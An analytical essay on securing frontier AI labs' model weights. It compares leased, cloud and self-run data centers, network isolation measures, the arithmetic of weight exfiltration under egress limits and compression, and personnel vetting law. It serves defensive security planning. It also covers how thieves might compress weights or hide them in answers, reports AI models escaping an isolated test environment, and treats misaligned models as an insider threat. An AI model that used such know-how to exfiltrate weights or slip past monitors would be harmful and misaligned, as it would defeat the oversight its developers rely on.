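In its November 2025 announcement with Fluidstack, Anthropic says that the sites in Texas and New York are custom built for it and will create about 800 permanent jobs, but not who will employ those people or run the servers. One clue is that Fluidstack leased more than 360 megawatts of space at Lake Mariner in western New York, where it would deploy AI chips, according to the law firm Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025). The landlord is TeraWulf, a data center developer, and Google guarantees $3.2 billion of the rent. Cooley does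 not name Anthropic as the user. Glenn K. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on these projects, thinks Anthropic's sites could overlap with ones that TeraWulf and others had already announced, or could be new.

If Anthropic's sites follow the Lake Mariner pattern, the lab has replaced a large cloud company's staff with Fluidstack's and added a landlord. That could still be an improvement, because Fluidstack doesn't compete with Anthropic in the way Google does, and a site with one customer needs no software to keep customers apart. But the lab still would not control the sites.

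Anthropic intended to lease and operate data centers itself and had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements for over 1 gigawatt in total, according to a June 2026 report by the technology publication The Information, relayed in Baltimore Star's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*. Anthropic did not immediately comment. Whether this amounts to direct control depends on whether "operate" covers the control plane or only the lab's own software.

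A lease that followed in July is the clearest public example of how the work is divided, though nobody has said whether it is part of the same plan. TeraWulf will build the buildings and permanent infrastructure at Hawesville, Kentucky, for $3.5 billion to $4 billion, and Anthropic will pay about $10 billion for the server racks and other computing equipment. TeraWulf expects to have about 95 full-time employees there, and Anthropic will have additional employees of its own, according to the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *TeraWulf Energy Plan Attachments*. It looks like TeraWulf will run the buildings and Anthropic will run the machines inside them.

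The landlord also remains a trusted party. Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test* reports that the lease lasts 20 years and that TeraWulf is moving its money toward sites it expects to own and operate. The first capacity at Hawesville should be ready in the second half of 2027, so the site can't yet have removed any trusted party. Techzine's *TeraWulf signs AI mega-deal with Anthropic* reports that TeraWulf is selling its majority stake in another AI data center project to Fluidstack. A lab's list of trusted parties can therefore go out of date because a site's owner changes, even while the lab is still a tenant in the same building.

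Anthropic also leases chips. Dina cites a Bloomberg report of a $35 billion loan, backed by Google, for leasing chips at five data centers. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, describes what seems to be the same deal but names the chip company Broadcom as guarantor of $29 billion. A lender or guarantor has no login, and owning the hardware or guaranteeing payment doesn't by itself give it access. The risk comes when the lab returns the equipment, because it has to be sure that none of its data remains on it. Global Data Center Hub notes that some of Anthropic's power contracts run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, which implies that leased machines could leave a site after about five years.

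The owners of Theseus Infrastructure, a company set up in August 2026, say in Macquarie's release that it will "develop, operate and lease" data center infrastructure. The release mentions neither servers nor management software, so it is unclear whether "operate" covers only power, cooling and physical access, which are a landlord's usual job, or the servers as well.

Dina describes the Theseus sites as dedicated to Anthropic alone, but the release calls Anthropic the "anchor tenant", which normally means the main tenant and leaves room for others. Any other tenants' staff and visitors would need to enter the building. One of the owners, GIC, manages Singapore's foreign reserves, so a lab worried about governments would want to know whether the owners can choose the site's staff. The companies have not disclosed this, or the sites' locations and sizes.

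OpenAI has moved both toward and away from direct control of its compute sites. Its Stargate venture began as a plan for about $500 billion of data centers, with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX as the other initial backers. By August 2026, OpenAI no longer relied mainly on Stargate and was making more use of AWS, Microsoft and Oracle, according to Compute Forecast's *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts*. It still controlled more than half a dozen sites under development, including a large campus at Abilene, Texas, and one in Wisconsin with Oracle.

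Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation*, reports that a $30 billion site in Georgia is the first that OpenAI designed and led itself, so partners must have led the earlier ones. Leading construction is also different from running the machines afterwards. Whatever happens in Georgia, OpenAI has returned to renting capacity, so it must again trust its providers' administrators. Several people who built up its data center business have left, some of them for Meta. They presumably no longer have accounts, but like the former AWS engineer, they know how the operation works.

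| Arrangement | Building | Servers | Control plane |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and Fluidstack, Texas and New York | Not public | Not public, perhaps Fluidstack | Not public |
| Anthropic's other reported leases, over 1 gigawatt | Landlords, mostly unnamed | Anthropic, if "operate" includes them | Not public |
| Anthropic at Hawesville | TeraWulf | Anthropic pays for them and probably runs them | Not public, probably Anthropic |
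| Theseus Infrastructure | Theseus | Not public | Not public |
| OpenAI's partner-led Stargate sites | Partners or their landlords | Probably the partner, such as Oracle | Probably the partner |
| OpenAI in Georgia | OpenAI led the design, operator unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI's cloud capacity | AWS, Microsoft, Oracle or their landlords | The provider | The provider |

The control plane matters most for theft, and the labs have disclosed the least about it. Hawesville is the site most likely to remove a trusted party. Even there, the change would protect only the models that Anthropic keeps off rented machines, and Anthropic is still renting more of them. It rents two clusters from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month under an agreement that runs to May 2029, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

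### The outsiders who usually remain

Even if a lab takes all the recommended steps, leasing a building, buying the servers, hiring its own administrators and running its own management software, it will probably still have to trust four kinds of outsider.

The landlord holds keys, runs the cameras and often employs the guards. Its staff have no login to the servers, and the lab can put its own locks on the server rooms, but someone must be able to open those rooms in a fire. The landlord's staff also see who comes and goes, and that information would help anyone planning to recruit or impersonate an employee.

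Power and cooling contractors used to work mostly outside the server rooms. Many AI servers now use liquid cooling piped to the racks, so a leak can bring a plumber within reach of the machines. Manufacturers can often connect remotely to the systems that control pumps and power equipment. If somebody has linked those systems to the network that manages the servers, perhaps to monitor both on one dashboard, the manufacturer's account becomes a possible route to the weights. The lab can remove that route by keeping the networks separate, but the contractors will still need to come in.

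Field engineers from the hardware makers are harder to do without, because they know things about their hardware that the lab's staff don't. They may bring their own laptops and diagnostic tools, but a lab can insist that they use its tools instead, empty a server before they touch it, and keep the disks. These precautions work for a single broken machine, but less well for a fault that appears only when thousands of chips are training together, because the engineer then needs to see the system running.

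Moving out of the cloud barely changes how much a lab must trust its firmware suppliers, who don't need to enter the building. A lab can test updates before installing them and refuse those it doesn't need, as a careful provider would, but it usually can't read the supplier's code. If someone steals the supplier's signing key, every site with that hardware is exposed, whether a provider or a lab runs it.

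Direct control can also remove the need to trust an outsider in one role but not in another. Google co-designs some of the chips that could go into the data centers Anthropic planned to lease, according to Baltimore Star. If Anthropic ran those sites itself, it would remove Google's cloud administrators from them, but it might still depend on Google, a rival lab, for the chips' firmware and for the engineers who understand it.

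## Setting the lab's own network isolation

A lab that runs its own site still has to trust its administrators, its landlord and the engineers who repair its hardware. Under Premise 4, controlling the network gives the lab some protection against all of them, because it can limit what anyone sends out. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* points out that weights can leave a data center only on a physical object or through its internet connection. Network isolation addresses only the connection. Someone could still carry out a large model on a portable disk, so the lab also needs locks, guards and searches.

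### Five measures, from weakest to strongest

The simplest measure is to deny outgoing connections by default. A machine can then contact an outside address only if someone has approved it, which stops most malicious software from reporting back to whoever planted it. According to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, OpenAI has such a policy and keeps its most sensitive technology on computers that never go online. But every approved connection is a possible way out. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes how AI models OpenAI was testing left an isolated environment through an unknown flaw in a service that supplied software packages.

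An egress limit (a cap on how fast data can leave) covers approved connections too. The AI safety group Redwood Research proposed it for AI labs in 2024 in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, which relies on the weights being unusually large. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) note in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network, however they broke in. The lab can set the limit in software, which an administrator can change, or install hardware that can't send data any faster.

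A stricter lab moves the machines that hold weights into an enclave, a separate network that runs only programs the lab has tested and cryptographically signed. Someone with a researcher's password can't simply run a program there that copies the weights. The enclave also has to include the storage for training snapshots. Traffic inside a training cluster is hard to inspect because the chips exchange enormous amounts of data over internal networks that have no inspection points, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026). The lab therefore has to rely more on controls at the cluster's boundary.

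One-way links, known as data diodes, are stronger because they restrict direction physically, typically with one end that can only transmit and another that can only receive. An inward diode lets the lab bring in data and software without opening a path out. A site that answers questions also has to send data out. An outward diode stops an attacker from using the same link to send commands in, but it can carry model weights as readily as answers, so it still needs an egress limit or a filter.

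The strongest measure is an air gap, which means no connection to outside networks. Data then enters and leaves only on physical media.

### How long the weights take to leave

Suppose a model has *N* parameters stored at *b* bits each. A thief who compresses the file *k*-fold and sends it at *r* bits per second needs

T = N × b / (k × r) seconds.

One trillion parameters at 16 bits come to 16 trillion bits, or 2 terabytes.

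| Egress limit | Uncompressed | Compressed 16-fold | Compressed 100-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 11.6 days | 1.9 days |
| 10 kilobits per second | 51 years | 3.2 years | 185 days |

The two compression columns come from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Compression for everyday use has to leave the model quick to run, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with extra training. Brown and colleagues shrank a model of 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter, which they call 16-fold compression (16 divided by 1.15 is about 14). After the repair, its score on a standard knowledge test had fallen only from 56.5 to 54.9 percent.

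Their other results are less clear. When they compressed a 7-billion-parameter model about tenfold and repaired it with much less training, its score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent. The 100-fold figure is an extrapolation from a 70-billion-parameter model whose compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals, but Brown and colleagues did not fully test whether that model still worked. Nobody has published such a test on a leading lab's model, but a lab setting a limit for the next several years should probably plan for the right-hand column.

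A limit also only slows a theft, which helps little if nobody is watching for it. If the lab has a fixed chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. At a 1 percent daily chance, a theft lasting 185 days succeeds about 16 percent of the time, and one lasting 11.6 days about 89 percent. Brown and colleagues assume a careful thief and a daily chance of only 0.1 percent, which would let even the 185-day theft succeed 83 percent of the time.

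The limit on outgoing data can't be set arbitrarily low, because customers need their answers. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits, and that a service has 100 million daily users. That adds up to 3 terabytes a day, which is more than the whole model. A single limit just high enough for this traffic, about 278 megabits per second, would let the uncompressed weights out in 16 hours. To give real protection, the lab has to set the limit below the rate that normal serving needs and then shrink its traffic to fit.

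In the LessWrong discussion of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a reply defending the proposal said the method depends on a lab's most capable model sending out about as much data as its weights contain, and called this reasonably likely. That may hold for an expensive model with few users, but on the figures above, a popular one would exceed that amount within a day. Spreading the traffic over 100 sites would lower each site's limit to 2.8 megabits per second and raise the time needed to copy the weights through one site to 67 days, unless the thief could take a different part of the model from each site.

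Text also compresses much better than weights. Rinberg and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, used a small language model to compress chatbot answers losslessly to roughly a tenth of their size. A copy of the small model outside the boundary restores the text. Asking the large model to rewrite its answers concisely reduced them further, to 3 or 4 percent of their original size. A tenfold saving would cut the 278 megabits to 28 and lengthen the theft of uncompressed weights to almost a week, although a thief who compressed the weights 16-fold would still need only 10 hours.

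In the most extreme scheme, the large model sends out only ten yes-or-no answers to questions from a small model outside, which uses them to correct its own work. This fixed 23 to 72 percent of the problems that the small model had got wrong and a larger one could solve on easier tests, and 7 to 38 percent on harder tests. The small model did nearly as well on the easier tests when it answered its own questions, so much of the gain there came from the questioning itself. Customers paying for the large model would often get performance much closer to the small model's.

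Images and speech make the problem worse. Brown and colleagues estimate that a user who also receives one image and half an hour of speech a day needs about a thousand times as much data as one who receives only text. They suggest generating speech and images on separate servers, so that only text has to cross the boundary around the main model.

A thief could still hide some weights inside ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking how likely each word fragment is to have come from the model, which puts an upper bound on how much a thief could hide. The check supplements an egress limit, and it fails if someone has trained the model to reveal its weights.

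### A design for training and research

The most detailed public design is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), a preliminary draft (version 0.1) from the task force that Thiergart co-leads. The design is for a lab whose AI is close to doing all of its own research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a lab's most valuable work to be internal, and the network they describe has no systems that the public can reach.

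The outer network is air-gapped, but it can connect several sites, and even offices in a city such as San Francisco, if each one meets the same building rules. Each link between them encrypts traffic with two devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

The weight enclaves are inside this network, each confined to a single facility. They run only signed code, and nobody may write and run programs interactively in them. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, even to the rest of the lab's network. Anything too large for the limit, such as a full copy of a model, travels on encrypted physical media.

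Research continues outside the enclaves. A protected model can write an experiment, which then runs on confined machines in the outer network. To stay under the limit, the lab can strip the model's written reasoning from its answers, or release only a high-level plan for weaker models to carry out.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their data limit may make it infeasible to train one model across distant sites, because the sites would have to exchange more data than it allows. They speculatively suggest a form of training in which couriers carry each site's updates to the others once a day. They have not yet set figures for the limit, and they acknowledge that it works only if the weights are much larger than the output the lab needs. They also leave open whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against the most capable states, even with two encryption devices, and whether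 suitable chips will be available in time.

Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but according to the acknowledgments, contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. Their involvement is not evidence that either lab plans to build such a site.

### A design for answering questions

In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart wondered whether a lab could still serve a model at all under SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) concludes that it could, in a restricted form. The proposed site runs only models the lab has finished training. It divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes to control the direction of traffic. Engineers formally verify the rules for passing data between parts, which means they prove mathematically that the rules behave as specified. Such a proof can rule out whole classes of programming error,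 but not a mistake in the specification.

RAND believes that proven technology is enough to build such a site today. It also recommends starting detailed design and prototypes, so its claim is more about the components than about a working data center. Limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

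Comer and Young (2026) give a better idea of what such restrictions involve in their March slides, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. They settle on a special-purpose site that tolerates delays, works intermittently and has very few people in the building. Comer works at RAND, and the slides may describe an earlier stage of the same project. Comer and Young see "limited upside" in the usual approach of adding controls to a general-purpose data center. If they are right, a lab can't build an ordinary site now and expect to bring it up to this level later.

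### What a tenant can already do

Anthropic introduced egress limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, six months before it announced its first data centers. Its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists attacks on cloud providers and cloud-hosted systems among the threats, so the lab evidently did not think it needed its own site first. Anthropic called the limits preliminary and published no figures for them. The accompanying announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, says the aim is to reach egress rates so low that the lab would very probably detect a theft before it finished. Setting the limits had the early benefit of forcing Anthropic to work out what data was leaving its systems. The lab also thought it might eventually have to move weights to air-gapped networks.

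On rented machines, a lab normally sets its network isolation through the provider's software. This isolation can stop a thief who has taken over a lab employee's account, but it is much weaker against a provider's administrator. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to apply equivalent controls, including protection against insiders, but a contract doesn't let the lab see whether an administrator has changed a setting.

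| Measure | On ordinary rented machines | What control of the site adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deny by default | Available through the provider's settings | The provider's administrators can't change the rules |
| Egress limit | Available in software | A hardware limit on every outgoing cable |
| Enclave for signed code | Partly available, for the lab's own software | Control of the management tools and network equipment beneath that software |
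| One-way links | Only if the provider installs them | Choice of the cables and the equipment at both ends |
| Air gap | Not available, since the provider manages the machines over a network | Power to disconnect every cable, including those for management and repair |

The last two measures, and the hardware version of an egress limit, work only if the lab knows about every cable. A limit on the main connection is useless if the management network has its own line out, or if a pump manufacturer has installed a modem for remote repairs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a design for letting an outside auditor check what a cluster has been computing, but it must also cover every wire that carries information out.

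Controlling the servers may not be enough to isolate the network, since cables run through walls and ducts that belong to the landlord. Thiergart and colleagues want a continuous sealed shell around the machines, shielding against radio signals, and hardened conduits for enclave traffic that leaves the shell. Their first draft covers only requirements that a lab must plan years ahead. A lab that leases an existing building may therefore be unable to isolate the site as it would like, while one that signs before construction can write the requirements into the lease.

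A provider could also build an air-gapped site for a single customer. The lab would then get the isolation without running the site, but would still have to trust the provider's staff inside. Premise 4 is therefore right about the strongest measures if the alternative is an ordinary cloud region, but weaker if the lab can afford a dedicated site. The premise is also only about what a lab could do, and a lab that connects its new site to the internet in the usual way gains very little isolation by moving.

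An air gap also shortens the list of trusted parties, because it removes manufacturers' and outside support staff's remote access, which could be abused from anywhere. They have to visit the site instead, where the lab can search and watch them.

### Why the limits apply to the lab's own staff

Network equipment can't distinguish a researcher from a thief using the researcher's account. If the lab exempts its senior engineers from an egress limit, a thief needs only one of their accounts to get around it. The limit therefore has to apply to everyone. At 1 megabit per second, the lab would need 185 days to copy its own model to another site. Exceptions build up easily because people have work to finish. In 2025, Anthropic said it still had work to do to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its security controls.

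Researchers would notice the enclave most. Many are used to changing a line of code, running it on the model and looking at the result, but under Thiergart and colleagues' rules, each change that touches the weights must first be tested and signed. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart warned that strict separation of information, as in government programs, would reduce labs' productivity too much, and that few engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data center. The connected offices in the later draft largely solve the relocation problem, but not the loss of productivity. OpenAI has already faced a version of that problem. When it divided up access to its projects, some staff found the restrictions almost impossible to work with, Maginative reports, and the company later adjusted them.

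OpenAI has since accepted further delays. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes controls that slow training cycles and require the lab to halt a flagged process if its teams can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A lab under commercial pressure will be tempted to loosen rules like these, particularly at a site built for cheap capacity. Customers' traffic has to get in and out of such a site, so the strictest isolation suits models that the lab keeps for internal research.

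Someone at the lab must also be able to change the limits, if only to replace broken equipment, and that person remains a trusted party. If the limits are software settings, anyone who takes over the right account can raise them from another country. To raise hardware limits, they must enter the building, where a guard or colleague may see them, and swap a device.

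## Vetting the people who remain

Under Premise 4, direct control also lets a lab decide how carefully to vet the people it still has to trust. Vetting covers checks before someone gets access and monitoring for as long as they have it.

The UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), a government body that advises on physical and personnel security, gives separate advice to companies that run data centers and to their customers. *People risks for owners* (2023) advises operators to screen everyone who may have access to critical assets, to match the depth of screening to the job, and to keep monitoring people after hiring them. *People risks for users* (2023) advises customers to "seek assurance" that the operator does this. Both define an insider as anyone who misuses legitimate access, including contractors and business partners, so the term covers a dishonest technician at a cloud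 company.

A tenant's contract can set a screening standard for the provider and its subcontractors, request a list of roles, and reserve the right to audit the provider or have someone removed. But the provider still runs the checks, judges the results and decides whether to investigate odd behavior. The customer may not even know who is doing the work, as the US Defense Department discovered with Microsoft's engineers in China. A lab that employs people directly can read their screening files itself and suspend someone's access the same day a concern arises.

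A lab that runs its own site may still depend on contractors. NPSA notes that operators often have few of their own staff on site, working alongside contractors who do the guarding, cleaning and maintenance. It recommends vetting contractors as strictly as employees, but says this often fails because companies hire contractors in a hurry and skip checks when the job is supposed to be short, then renew the contract for years without revisiting the checks. A lab rushing to open a site is likely to skip checks too, and if it does, it may well leave them undone when it renews the contracts.

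### The SL5 draft's five levels

The Frontier Model Forum, the leading labs' industry body, recommends programs to detect insider threats in its *Issue Brief* on basic security practices. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues goes much further. Under it, a lab assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels (SenL-1 to SenL-5), based on the position's access to protected models and the systems that secure them, and reviews these levels every year.

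| Level | Screening | What the employee agrees to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SenL-1, ordinary corporate access | Disclosure form, repeated every 18 months | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form | As SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Also to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the employee and with references | Also to follow two-person approval and give notice of travel |
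| SenL-5, custodians of the weights | As SenL-4, repeated every 13 months | Also to follow special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure form is a private version of the SF-86, the questionnaire for US security clearances. The government form asks about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign travel, debts, drug use and criminal record. A lab can check answers to its own version only against sources that a private company may lawfully see.

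The draft's strictest rules apply in "Red Zones", hardened rooms that contain every machine with a network path to the protected models. Only people at SenL-5 may enter unescorted, and at least two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and vendors, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and the lab logs what they do.

Sensitive operations on the weights also need two people's approval, and at least one of them must be a SenL-5 custodian. Thiergart and colleagues want the lab to enforce this technically, for example by splitting a cryptographic key between the two people, so that neither can waive the rule.

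The escort rule is weaker because a SenL-5 escort may understand a visiting engineer's work no better than Microsoft's "digital escorts" did. For escorts to catch sabotage as well as the theft of a disk, a lab would have to choose people with the relevant technical skill.

### One technician, from hiring to departure

Suppose a lab needs someone to replace failed parts in a Red Zone. An escort for every repair would be impractical, so the lab rates the job SenL-5.

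The candidate completes the disclosure form and agrees to a background report. The lab interviews the candidate and the references, then compares their accounts. Unexplained gaps matter, as do debts or foreign ties that someone could use to pressure the candidate. If the lab lets the technician start before the checks are finished, the draft requires other safeguards in the meantime, which could include an escort.

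Once cleared, the technician enters through a pair of interlocking doors that admit one person at a time, and works beside a second SenL-5 colleague. The technician still has capable access to the weights, but the colleague and the door records make it harder to misuse that access unnoticed.

Between the 13-month checks, the technician reports foreign contacts and planned travel, and the lab examines how the technician uses its most restricted systems. If the technician starts opening racks that have no repair ticket, that alone could be a paperwork mistake. The draft requires an insider threat program that brings together information security, personnel security, legal, human resources and physical security staff, because one of these teams may know something that makes the behavior more suspicious. The lab can suspend the technician's access while it investigates.

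When the technician leaves, the lab has to close every account, cancel the badge, recover equipment and change any shared passwords. NPSA warns that an insider may act after the job has officially ended. The technician will also still know the site's layout and routines. SenL-5 agreements include restrictions that apply after employment. But in California, where many labs are based, courts generally won't enforce a promise not to join a competitor, though a promise to keep secrets is still binding.

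At a provider's site the steps could be identical on paper, but the lab would probably never hear about the racks.

AI agents that do some of the technician's work are hard to vet this way. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) apply ideas from personnel security to AI systems. They think these systems vary in trustworthiness as people do and can cause harm, especially if an outsider subverts them. But an agent has no references to interview, and an update can change its behavior overnight. Thiergart and colleagues regard misaligned or compromised models as a distinct insider threat, but their first draft contains no measures specifically for it. Until a later draft adds some, the lab's best option is probably to limit what an agent's account can access.

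### What a private employer may not do

A lab can set its own standards, but it has much weaker powers than a government, and the largest gap is in information. The US government checks cleared people against its own records, commercial data, social media and watchlists, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the federal law on continuous vetting. A private employer can't search intelligence files, so a lab almost certainly won't know if a foreign spy agency is already in touch with a candidate, even when the government may.

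FBI criminal records are mostly closed to private employers. In 2008 the FBI explained that state and local employment checks need a state law that requires fingerprinting and has the US Attorney General's approval. Congress has opened the records for some kinds of work, and the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Criminal History Record Information for Non-criminal Justice Purposes* (2024) lists private security officers among them. A lab may therefore be able to get FBI checks on its guards but not on its administrators. The records also have gaps, and *Criminal History Records*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, recommended steps to make them more complete.

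Three federal statutes restrict what the lab can do with the sources that remain.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers background reports that an employer buys from an outside agency. Under the U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports*, the lab must tell the candidate in a separate written document that it may get a report, and must have the candidate's written consent. Before rejecting someone because of the report, it must give them a copy and a description of their rights. Federal agencies are exempt from this pre-rejection notice in some national security investigations, but labs are not, so a spy whom a lab rejects may learn which information led to the rejection.

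The Act also limits what the report can contain. Agencies generally have to leave out arrests and most other damaging items more than seven years old, though they can still report older convictions. This limit doesn't apply to jobs that pay $75,000 a year or more, so a lab could learn less about a guard or junior technician who enters the server rooms every night than about a researcher who never does. Raising the technician's salary to $75,000 would lift the limit.

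The Employee Polygraph Protection Act forbids most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting a lie detector test, or punishing someone for refusing one. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #36* (2008) lists the exemptions. Governments are exempt, and the federal government can test contractors' employees who do intelligence or counterintelligence work. Security firms may test people applying for guard jobs at certain sites that affect national security or public safety. Any private employer may ask an employee to take a polygraph after an incident that caused the employer economic loss, if the employee had access to the property and the employer reasonably suspects the employee was involved. A lab could perhaps use this exemption after a theft of weights, but not to screen its administrators, and the employee could refuse the test.

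The Immigration and Nationality Act stops a lab from hiring only US citizens as a crude defense against foreign espionage. The U.S. Code's *Unfair immigration-related employment practices* prohibits discrimination by citizenship status or national origin in hiring. The regulation on FindLaw allows selection by citizenship where a law, an executive order or a government contract requires it. Export controls don't provide such an exception, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) explains, although some employers assume they do. The export rules contain no hiring requirements, and permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum can see export-controlled material on the same terms as citizens.

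This restriction hinders the lab less than it might seem to, because citizenship is a poor guide to loyalty and many of the people who build frontier models are immigrants. The lab can still ask every candidate about foreign contacts, as long as it does not treat people differently because of where they come from.

Thiergart and colleagues note that state laws may also make their monitoring infeasible in California and Illinois. The Illinois law they cite requires employers to get written consent before collecting biometric data, such as the fingerprints or face scans that many secure doors use. Thiergart and colleagues also haven't settled how to screen non-US citizens, or staff in foreign offices, to an equivalent standard.

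### Whether vetting works

*Personnel Security*, a chapter in the 1990s report of Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan's US commission on government secrecy, says vetting mainly aims to judge whether past behavior raises concern about future reliability. That works best on people whose past already contains a warning. In 2013, NPSA's predecessor published a study of more than 120 insider cases in the UK. About 76 percent of the insiders had decided to act on their own initiative after joining, and only 6 percent had joined in order to do harm. The true share of infiltrators may be higher, because the study could count only insiders who had been caught, and well-trained spies are the hardest to catch. The study is still good evidence that a check at hiring isn't enough.

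Rarity causes another difficulty. In 2003 the US National Research Council reviewed the evidence on polygraphs and worked through a hypothetical organization with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. A fairly accurate test, set to catch eight of the spies, would also flag about 1,600 honest people. In general, if a share *b* of staff are malicious, and a test flags a share *s* of those and a share *f* of everyone else, the chance that a flagged person is malicious is

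P = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b)).

Here *b* is 0.001, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is about 0.16, so P is about 0.5 percent. The organization could set the test to flag only about 40 honest people, but the test would then miss eight of the ten spies. The Council concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for screening employees in general. On that evidence, a lab loses little by being unable to use them.

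The same arithmetic applies to debts, foreign contacts and odd working hours, which are all far more common than espionage. A lab therefore can't fire everyone who shows one of these warning signs. It can look more closely at those people, or temporarily move them to work with less access, which harms an honest employee much less than losing the job.

Several insiders have done great damage after passing government vetting. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began spying for Moscow in 1985, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA) with a top secret clearance, copied a huge number of classified files and gave many of them to journalists in 2013. Jack Teixeira, an IT specialist in the Air National Guard with a top secret clearance, posted classified documents in online chat groups in 2022 and 2023. The Air Force's inspector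 general found that people in Teixeira's unit had noticed his suspicious behavior several times, and that some had deliberately not reported all they knew.

These cases can't show how well vetting works overall. Around four million people in the United States have been eligible for access to classified information in recent years, and very few of them are known to have leaked any. That might be because vetting removes or deters dangerous people, or because few people want to leak. Testing which explanation is right would require giving secrets to unvetted people, and nobody has run that experiment.

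The cases do show which weaknesses survive vetting. Snowden's is the most relevant to a lab because his technical job gave him access to the files. After the leak, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, announced a two-person rule for system administrators and a plan to cut their number by about 90 percent. An agency with some of the strongest vetting powers in the world had decided that it also needed to rely less on any one administrator. A lab with weaker powers has more reason to do so. Thiergart and colleagues similarly call two-person approval particularly important because private vetting is limited.

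Teixeira's case shows a weakness in continuous monitoring, which depends on colleagues reporting what they see. At a young company where staff are friends and work odd hours, many will be reluctant to report one another. NPSA recommends confidential ways to report concerns about anyone with access, including managers. A lab also has to show staff that a report normally leads to a conversation rather than to someone being fired.

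Vetting also does little against hijacked accounts. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of the risk from each employee comes from malice and three-quarters from outsiders taking over the employee's account. Vetting that stops half of malicious employees would then cut the total risk by only an eighth. Limits on what each account can do would reduce both kinds of risk.

Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5, which is meant to resist operations with budgets of up to $1 billion. The SL5 Task Force (2026) updated the standard on June 4 and now seems less confident in a purely private scheme. *PS-3 Personnel Screening* now offers two ways to vet people with unescorted access to the weights. A lab can adopt the five-level scheme by itself, or it can enter a formal partnership in which the government investigates staff and decides whom to clear.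 The task force expects the partnership to give the strongest assurance but thinks it may need new legal authority. It calls vetting at the highest levels an active area of research, and the screening rule no longer mentions the private SF-86.

### Screened staff without direct control

Large cloud companies already run separate regions for government customers, with staff who have passed extra checks. Amazon, for example, says that US citizens on US soil operate its GovCloud regions, and it staffs other regions for classified work with people who hold security clearances.

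The scope of the screening depends on the job. FedRAMP, the US government's security program for cloud services, sets minimum requirements for how often it is repeated. At the program's High level, as Cloudaware's *PS-3 Personnel Screening (L)(M)(H)* reproduces the rule, investigators re-examine holders of top secret clearances in the fifth year, secret clearances in the tenth and confidential clearances in the fifteenth. They also re-examine people in high-impact positions of public trust in the fifth year, but never those in low-risk positions or most moderate-risk ones. The SL5 draft's intervals of 13 to 18 months are much shorter, but a government investigation covers far more each time, and continuous checks may cover some of the years between investigations.

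Screening the staff of one region doesn't necessarily cover everyone who can affect that region, such as someone who signs firmware at a manufacturer or the engineers who directed Microsoft's escorts.

Labs already benefit from this screening in one narrow setting, which is serving government agencies and companies with similar legal requirements. Amazon offers Claude models in GovCloud, and Anthropic has supplied versions of Claude for classified networks, so some copies of Claude's weights sit on machines that screened staff maintain. There is no well-known case of a lab obtaining such staff for its main training clusters or its ordinary public service. This is weak evidence that none has, because a lab and its provider might keep the arrangement confidential. Price is a likely obstacle, and so is capacity, since government regions are much smaller than commercial ones.

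A provider's government region can select staff more strictly than a lab's own site. If a government contract requires US citizens, the provider may lawfully select staff by citizenship for that work. A lab that runs a purely commercial site can't lawfully do so, and it can't avoid the law by asking a provider to do the selecting. Premise 4 is therefore only partly right about vetting. Direct control gives the lab the evidence about each person and the power to act on it quickly, but a provider with government contracts may have access to better evidence.

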